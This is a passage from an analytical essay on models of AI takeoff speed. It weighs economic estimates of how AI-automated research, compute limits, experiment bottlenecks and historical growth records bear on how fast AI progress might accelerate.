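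The extrapolation goes far beyond the largest model trained, which had 29 million parameters, and still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The experiments also covered only pretraining, so reinforcement learning could follow a different pattern. But the gap was already widening within the experiments, which is evidence that gains depend on scale even without the extrapolation.

An algorithm like this can make progress appear to continue when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose a new type of network saves twice as much computing with every tenfold increase in scale, and training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as they have for notable models. After the switch, efficiency will seem to improve 1.5-fold every year when measured against the old network, but not at all when measured against the new one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one sequence of modern models improves by 63% a year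 measured against LSTMs and by 0% measured against ordinary transformers.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two growth rates from this work, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. If research effort triples every year, these imply returns of 0.4 and 0.8. Neither figure clearly applies to a company with a fixed number of chips, because the higher one includes gains from scaling up and the lower one describes models much smaller than any such company would train.

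In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms then stop helping once $A$ exceeds $T$, so even a brilliant automated researcher would need more chips to make further progress. They reply that companies may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they were planning such runs, and that they would look for different ones if compute were fixed. This is reasonable, but there is no record of a leading company working for years without more compute, so nobody knows how well that search would go.

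Algorithms that help only at large scale also make small experiments less useful, because a small test can miss the value of a good idea. This gives some support to Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which experiments have to grow with the models. Researchers can partly get around the problem by learning to extrapolate from small runs. If AI became much better at this than people, a fixed stock of chips would yield more useful experiments, and estimates based on human researchers would overstate the bottleneck.

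### The record of the models

With its original inputs, Davidson's 2023 model predicted that AI would be able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work in about 2036 and all of it by 2040. The 2036 date already looks too late. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of US tasks in mid-2026, although AI can affect a task without being able to do it. Compute grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed, so the error was mainly in the inputs. The model was mainly about the time between the two milestones, and its prediction of that hasn't been tested yet.

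Some of the model's dates depended on the shape of a curve that was not estimated from data. A single formula set the difficulty of automating every task, so making the hardest tasks a thousand times harder to automate, while keeping the 20% mark fixed, made the easiest tasks easier. AI then reached 6% of tasks, the point at which investment takes off in the model, about two and a half years sooner.

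*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarizes the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, as a fast takeoff in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates of labor uplift at Anthropic for spring 2026 imply that, if compute was fixed, algorithms improved 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR's figures for October imply roughly 1.9 to 2.5 times.

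The scenario has been close so far, but only its easier predictions have been tested. Its dates for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers (March 2027) and for superintelligence (the end of 2027) are still to come. The match is also weak evidence for the equations behind the scenario, because they contained the error about boosts to research that the forecasters later corrected.

No takeoff model has had a test of its feedback loop comparable to McFadden's forecast for BART, so modelers often enter their uncertainty about parameters as ranges. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses log-uniform ranges, in which a parameter is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, and runs the model many times with random draws from them. One input is how many times as efficient software could become after full automation before reaching its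 limits, which ranges from a million to $10^{16}$. The resulting probabilities fairly summarize what the modelers believe, but running more simulations adds no evidence about the parameters.

### Data that would identify the parameters

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from statistical work on existing records, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. Random assignment would break the link between cheap chips and large models that undermined estimates from the price data. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies also assign staff at random. They admit that this is expensive, and suggest adding AI workers to some teams instead of people.

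The size of the change matters more than the number of teams. Doubling labor separates the two curves above by only 6%, which ordinary differences between teams could easily hide. A tenfold change would make the gap much easier to see. In these functions, how scarce compute is depends only on the ratio of labor to compute, so a company can make a tenfold change without hiring anyone by cutting a team's compute to a tenth of its usual level. The team would then produce 0.32 times as much research under Cobb-Douglas and 0.18 times as much with $\sigma = 0.5$.

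Small teams can't reproduce everything about a large company. If the best ideas show their value only in very large runs, an experiment needs such runs, which few organizations can afford. Ho and Whitfill concede this and propose testing separately how well algorithms developed in small runs work in large ones. They would also test how much progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms, because a shortage of data could limit progress even if compute did not.

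Surveying managers would be much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. The last answer would be evidence about $\lambda$. If doubling everything raises the rate of progress 1.6-fold, $\lambda$ is $\log_2 1.6 \approx 0.68$. The first two answers would be much weaker evidence about $\sigma$, again because a doubling is too small a change. Managers would have to distinguish a gain of 41% from one of 33%, which may be hard, given that the programmers in METR's 2025 trial didn't know whether AI made them faster or slower. Asking what would happen with a tenth of the compute would be more useful, especially if some managers have experienced a shortage.

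Spending shares need no experiment at all. If a company buys its inputs at the lowest cost, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so the growth of research effort is an average of the inputs' growth rates weighted by those shares. The missing figure is spending on AI workers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. Suppose staff double in a year, experiment compute triples and computing for AI workers rises a hundredfold, while efficiency triples. If AI workers account for 1% of spending, and staff and experiments split the rest one to two, effort grows 2.7-fold and the return to research is 1.1. If AI workers account for 10%, effort grows 3.8-fold and the return is 0.8. (This treats growth as steady, which a hundredfold rise makes doubtful.)

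Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want policymakers to consider making companies report these shares to governments and outside auditors. They would also have companies report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and how much compute, data and slow training runs limit research. Other items, such as incidents involving AI systems that companies use internally, concern oversight more than speed. These items draw on *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which Chan and four others published in March 2026.

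The most valuable records for estimating takeoff speed would be yearly figures for spending on staff, experiments and AI workers since 2022, and measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. The first would replace Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio with actual data, and the second would show how much progress depends on growing compute. A company could publish both without revealing its algorithms, though competitors would learn something about its strategy.

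Randomized experiments would vary labor and compute separately, whereas the two rose together in these records. But any experiment run soon would measure how people use chips and AI assistants. An elasticity estimated that way applies to fully automated research only if AI systems choose and run experiments much as people do.

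## Which relationships should break under automation?

The first question on the earlier checklist is whether the change is inside the observed range. Full automation is outside that range for every relationship in the models, because no AI company has yet done its research without people. We can still ask what has kept each relationship stable so far and which way it would move if that changed.

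| Relationship | What holds it in place | What would change it | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task speedup to research speedup | People do part of every project | AI takes over the last human tasks | Faster, unless experiments or checking then set the pace |
| Capability to compute | Companies look for algorithms that suit ever larger training runs | Compute stops growing | Slower, at least until companies find algorithms for a fixed budget |
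| Return to research | People find easy and hard ideas in a fairly steady mix | AI changes the mix | Slower if AI finds only easy ideas, faster if it finds ideas people would miss |
| Compute to labor | Companies can buy chips but have to hire people | AI workers run on chips | Faster, until experiments run short of chips |
| Capability to adoption | Firms reorganize slowly around a new technology | AI takes over jobs without any reorganization | Faster economic growth, with little direct effect on AI research |

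Adoption has the longest record of the five. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam in the US economy until 1920. Much of that delay came from rebuilding factories. An AI that could take over a job the way a new employee does would need less rebuilding, so the delay could be much shorter.

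### Removing the last human step

By Amdahl's law, if people still do 2% of the work, research can speed up at most 50-fold. That limit disappears when AI takes over the remaining 2%, but the speedup then depends on what else takes time.

Suppose people still do 2 hours of what used to be a 100-hour project. The last row of the table adds 10 hours of waiting for experiments, which AI can't shorten.

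| AI's speed compared with a person's | Speedup with 2 human hours | Speedup with none | Gain from removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50x | 25x | 50x | 2x |
| 1,000x | 48x | 1,000x | 21x |
| 1,000x, plus 10 hours of waiting | 9.1x | 10.9x | 1.2x |

While people still worked those 2 hours, a study of whole projects would find that the AI systems in the first two rows differed by less than a factor of 2. Once people no longer did that work, the systems would differ by a factor of 20. The table also assumes that AI speeds up the last tasks to be automated as much as the others. Those tasks may be last because AI is bad at them, and if AI does them no faster than a person, automating them saves no time.

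### AI workers that run on chips

OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022. A workforce of AI systems could grow much faster, because its size depends on the number of chips and how much work each chip does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. By another estimate, the computing needed to get a fixed score on a test of science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. A company that kept pace with both could run about ten times as many AI workers of a given quality every year, without hiring anyone.

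Automation undermines the best available method for estimating how well labor can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu compared wages with the price of compute, but AI workers run on compute. When chips get cheaper, AI labor and experiments get cheaper together, and both compete for the same chips. Redwood Research's formula implies that a company with no human researchers would do best to give 55% of its research chips to AI workers and 45% to experiments.

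*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies the same idea to the whole economy. Growth is normally limited because economic output can buy machines but not people. If output could also buy AI workers, doubling output would let the economy double its workers, machines and research spending. The extra research would raise productivity by a factor of about $2^{0.32} \approx 1.25$ if the historical return to research of 0.32 still holds. Together, these changes would raise output 2.5-fold, more than the initial doubling, so growth would accelerate. If land, energy and other fixed inputs meant that doubling workers and machines raised output only 1.5-fold, output would rise about 1.9-fold after including the productivity gain, and growth would slow.

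Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. In their simplest model, which assumes no new technology, an economy that saves 20% of its income could grow 30% a year. The estimate assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does, and developing such software is the hard part.

### Capability and efficiency

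Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under the Jones equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, along with the assumption that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one.

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, therefore divides research into tasks and follows two quantities. *Capability*, in a narrower sense than elsewhere, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Let $L$ be the number of human researchers, $X$ the AI workforce measured in equivalent researchers, $\alpha$ the share of tasks AI can do, and $\sigma$ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Research effort can't exceed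 either of two limits:

$$L + X \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and AI workers equivalent to another 900. Research effort can't exceed that of 1,000 people, even if AI learns to do every task, because the AI workers have to spread themselves over more tasks. If AI can do only half the tasks, unlimited AI workers would raise effort to at most 590 people's worth, using Tadepalli's $\sigma$ of 0.61. (With $\sigma = 0$, this second limit is Amdahl's law, and it would be 200.)

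For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, both limits have to rise fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must be above 1:

- **Efficiency.** AI's output per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is $0.92/0.86 \approx 1.07$.
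- **Capability.** METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the work that people still have to do. Together with $\sigma$, this gives a return of 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, but the efficiency return is only just above it. When Tadepalli ran the model with many plausible combinations of inputs, both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence.

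In this model, people always keep some share of the tasks, and progress can accelerate without full automation if that share shrinks fast enough. That makes the question easier to study with today's data, but the answer depends on the 60% rule continuing to hold. At the recent pace, the time horizon would double five more times in less than two years, which by this rule would remove 99% of the work people still do. The rule comes from 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI, which are not a sample of what AI researchers do. METR has also timed people on very few tasks longer than a day, though the longest tasks are the ones that matter here.

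The efficiency return is even less certain. Tadepalli combined four estimates, and taken separately they give very different answers.

| Source of the estimate | Growth per year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running models at a fixed test score | 3.2x | 1.36 |
| Pretraining of language models | 2.7x | 1.15 |
| Computer vision | 2.5x | 1.07 |
| Pretraining gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1x | 0.10 |

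The first estimate is closest to what the model needs, but it covers a small set of models over a short period. The last one excludes gains that appear only at larger scales, since a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't count on those gains.

Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent an acceleration even if both conditions hold. He also leaves out AI with better judgment than any human researcher, for example about which research directions to choose. Within a single task, his model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so such an AI would count only as more ordinary workers. Its better judgment could make takeoff faster than any estimate based on human researchers, and nobody has data on such judgment.

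### Picking the low apples

AI could also speed up research at first and then run out of things it can improve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. It picks quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If $\lambda$ is the share of apples the robot can reach, the share left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H},$$

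where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how quickly each finds apples. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do ($r_A = 1$, $r_H = 0.2$).

| Spending | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 82% |
| 2 | 48% | 67% |
| 5 | 40% | 37% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% |

The agents are far ahead early on, but they always leave at least 40% of the apples. Spending twice as much on them doesn't help, because the extra agents look for the same apples. The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents, which leaves half the apples, and everything after that on people. The agents save about 3.5 units of human work. But people still pick the remaining apples at the same proportional rate as before, so research jumps ahead once and doesn't become permanently faster.

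The evidence for this pattern in AI research was fairly good in spring 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, participants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%, while two changes from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 helped, for a total gain of 11%, but most of these adjusted existing settings. In METR's test that July, agents also made easy gains and then nearly stopped improving.

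These examples are evidence about how agents' returns diminish, but they are a poor guide to what today's agents can achieve, because each new AI model can make discoveries that earlier ones could not. Cunningham and Shetty say that frequent releases would probably blend the resulting jumps into smooth progress. They also say that each human discovery may put further discoveries within reach, which the basic model leaves out. Progress could then look like a lasting acceleration as long as better AI models kept arriving.

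In this model, AI research becomes self-sustaining if each generation of agents improves the next by more than the previous one improved it. That depends on how many easy improvements remain at each stage. We can't infer this from the historical growth of algorithmic efficiency, which combines shallow and deep discoveries in a single number. A return to research estimated from that history could therefore be right for human researchers but much too high for agents that find only shallow discoveries.

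### Growth spurts and the cost of checking

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem, in which AI improves one part of training but not another. Suppose training needs two processes whose computing costs add up. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are their efficiencies, then overall efficiency $A$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

Both start at 1, and AI improves only $A_2$.

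| Improvement in $A_2$ | Improvement in $A$ | Effect on $A$ of another 1% in $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5% |
| 10x | 1.8x | 0.09% |
| 100x | 1.98x | 0.01% |

Overall efficiency can at most double. The feedback loop may be strong enough to accelerate progress at first, but it weakens as $A_2$ improves, because each further improvement does less for the next generation of AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt*. How long it lasts depends on how much of the cost AI can reduce. If $A_2$ accounted for 90% of the original cost instead of half, overall efficiency could rise tenfold before the spurt ended.

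Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no AI can more than double its efficiency by rewriting it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new type of network. If so, checking could limit research even after AI does all of it. Suppose a company can test ten ideas a week at full scale, and one in ten works. An AI that proposes a thousand ideas a week still gives the company one success a week, unless its ideas are better or it can tell which are good without testing them. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the company would have five successes a week with the same chips.

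The success rate is hard to predict from studies of coding speed, which mostly measure how quickly people produce something to test.

### Do the models survive the Lucas critique?

The Lucas critique applies to structural models too when they get their parameters from a period that AI may bring to an end.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is a good test case. In its model, tasks substitute poorly for one another ($\sigma = 0.3$), so the least productive tasks limit output. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. Research improves the machines, and faster growth funds more research.

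By one estimate, machines' productivity at their tasks in US private business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster since 1950 than people's productivity at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated.

Jones and Tonetti then make two projections. One assumes that machines keep improving as they have across private business, and the other assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

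| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Income growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | Nearly 10% a year in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the private business version, growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people, so economists could not tell from growth statistics during that time which case they were in. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls to a low rate in the second.

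The forecasts are still changing. February 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) put income in 2060 at 19% above trend, and the March paper lowered this to 13%. The estimates of past automation are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, a measurement they call "heroic." If the true rate of automation were half what they estimated, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

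Whether growth explodes in the long run depends on a number they call $\Phi$, which has to be above 1. They give the approximation

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + x/(1-\sigma)}{3\%},$$

where $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. In the private business version, $x$ is 1.7% and $\Phi$ is just under 1. With an $x$ of 1.8%, or a slightly higher $\sigma$, it would be just over 1. The forecast for 2075 would barely change, because growth takes very long to build up when $\Phi$ is close to 1, but the conclusion about the long run would be reversed.

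Coey (2026) asks in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* whether parameters like these are structural. Jones and Tonetti's equation for new ideas has the same form as the one used for AI research. In their equation, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, so the return to research, $\lambda/\beta$, is one-third. Coey argues that AI may help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would lower $\beta$, and choose better directions, which would raise $\lambda$. $\Phi$ is proportional to $\lambda/\beta$, so if AI lowered $\beta$ from 3 to 2, $\Phi$ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4.

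Coey also objects that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks in a fixed pattern, when companies would direct research at the bottlenecks because removing them would be so profitable. This is close to Lucas's original point that people change their behavior when conditions change. But companies have always had a reason to remove bottlenecks, and the historical data already reflect their efforts. For the objection to hold, AI would have to make those efforts more successful than before.

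So far, the evidence that it does is mostly anecdotal, as Coey admits, so the objection shows only that the calibration could fail. It also applies to models that forecast faster takeoffs. Tadepalli's $\sigma$ for research tasks, for instance, comes from a model of the whole economy, and nobody has measured whether tasks in AI research substitute for each other in the same way.

### Have bottlenecks always won?

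Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's strong reply to people who expect AI to be different. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all transformed the economy, and many of them also automated part of research, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year for 150 years. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive.

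This record is good evidence that cheap, rapidly improving machines don't by themselves cause explosive growth. When one task became nearly free, other tasks became the bottleneck. Anyone who forecasts a takeoff from AI's speed on coding tasks should explain why other tasks won't become the bottleneck again.

But in each of those cases, people still did the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that $\sigma$ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The paper also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI had much effect.

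That argument goes too far, since a shortage of energy or materials would limit growth just as a shortage of people would. Still, it is about the right disagreement. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is slow because people improve slowly at the tasks they keep. If machines took over those tasks, the next bottleneck would be something that money can expand, such as power plants or chip factories, and the historical rate of human improvement would no longer limit growth. For AI research, the obvious candidate is compute for experiments. The history of automation is a good reason to expect a bottleneck there, but it provides no estimate of the bottleneck's severity.

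### What can long-run growth history add?

The steady 2% growth since 1870 comes from a single regime, in which economic growth didn't produce more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu look further back, to when the food supply limited the population. Better technology fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth gradually accelerated. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed as countries got richer, and world economic growth stopped rising.

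The Jones equation can account for both periods. In the first, progress increased the number of people who could have ideas, but in the second this feedback largely disappeared. AI workers would restore it, because money could again buy more researchers. The change between the two periods is the best historical evidence that the link between compute and labor matters, because growth changed in the expected direction when a similar link weakened.

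The evidence still concerns only one change of regime. Economists knew the outcome when they developed the theory, so it isn't a forecast in the sense of the checklist's last question. The data for distant centuries are poor, and some economists think institutions explain long-run growth better than population does. The steady 2% growth rate could mean that great inventions have little effect on growth, or, as Jones suggests, that growth would have slowed down without them. We can't tell which, because we can't observe how the United States would have grown without electricity.

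Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They caution against confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models to conditions in which no one has tested them. Historical evidence is even less informative about speed. Each cycle of the old feedback loop took at least as long as children take to grow up, while a new generation of AI takes months, and no earlier economy shows how much of that difference would translate into faster growth.
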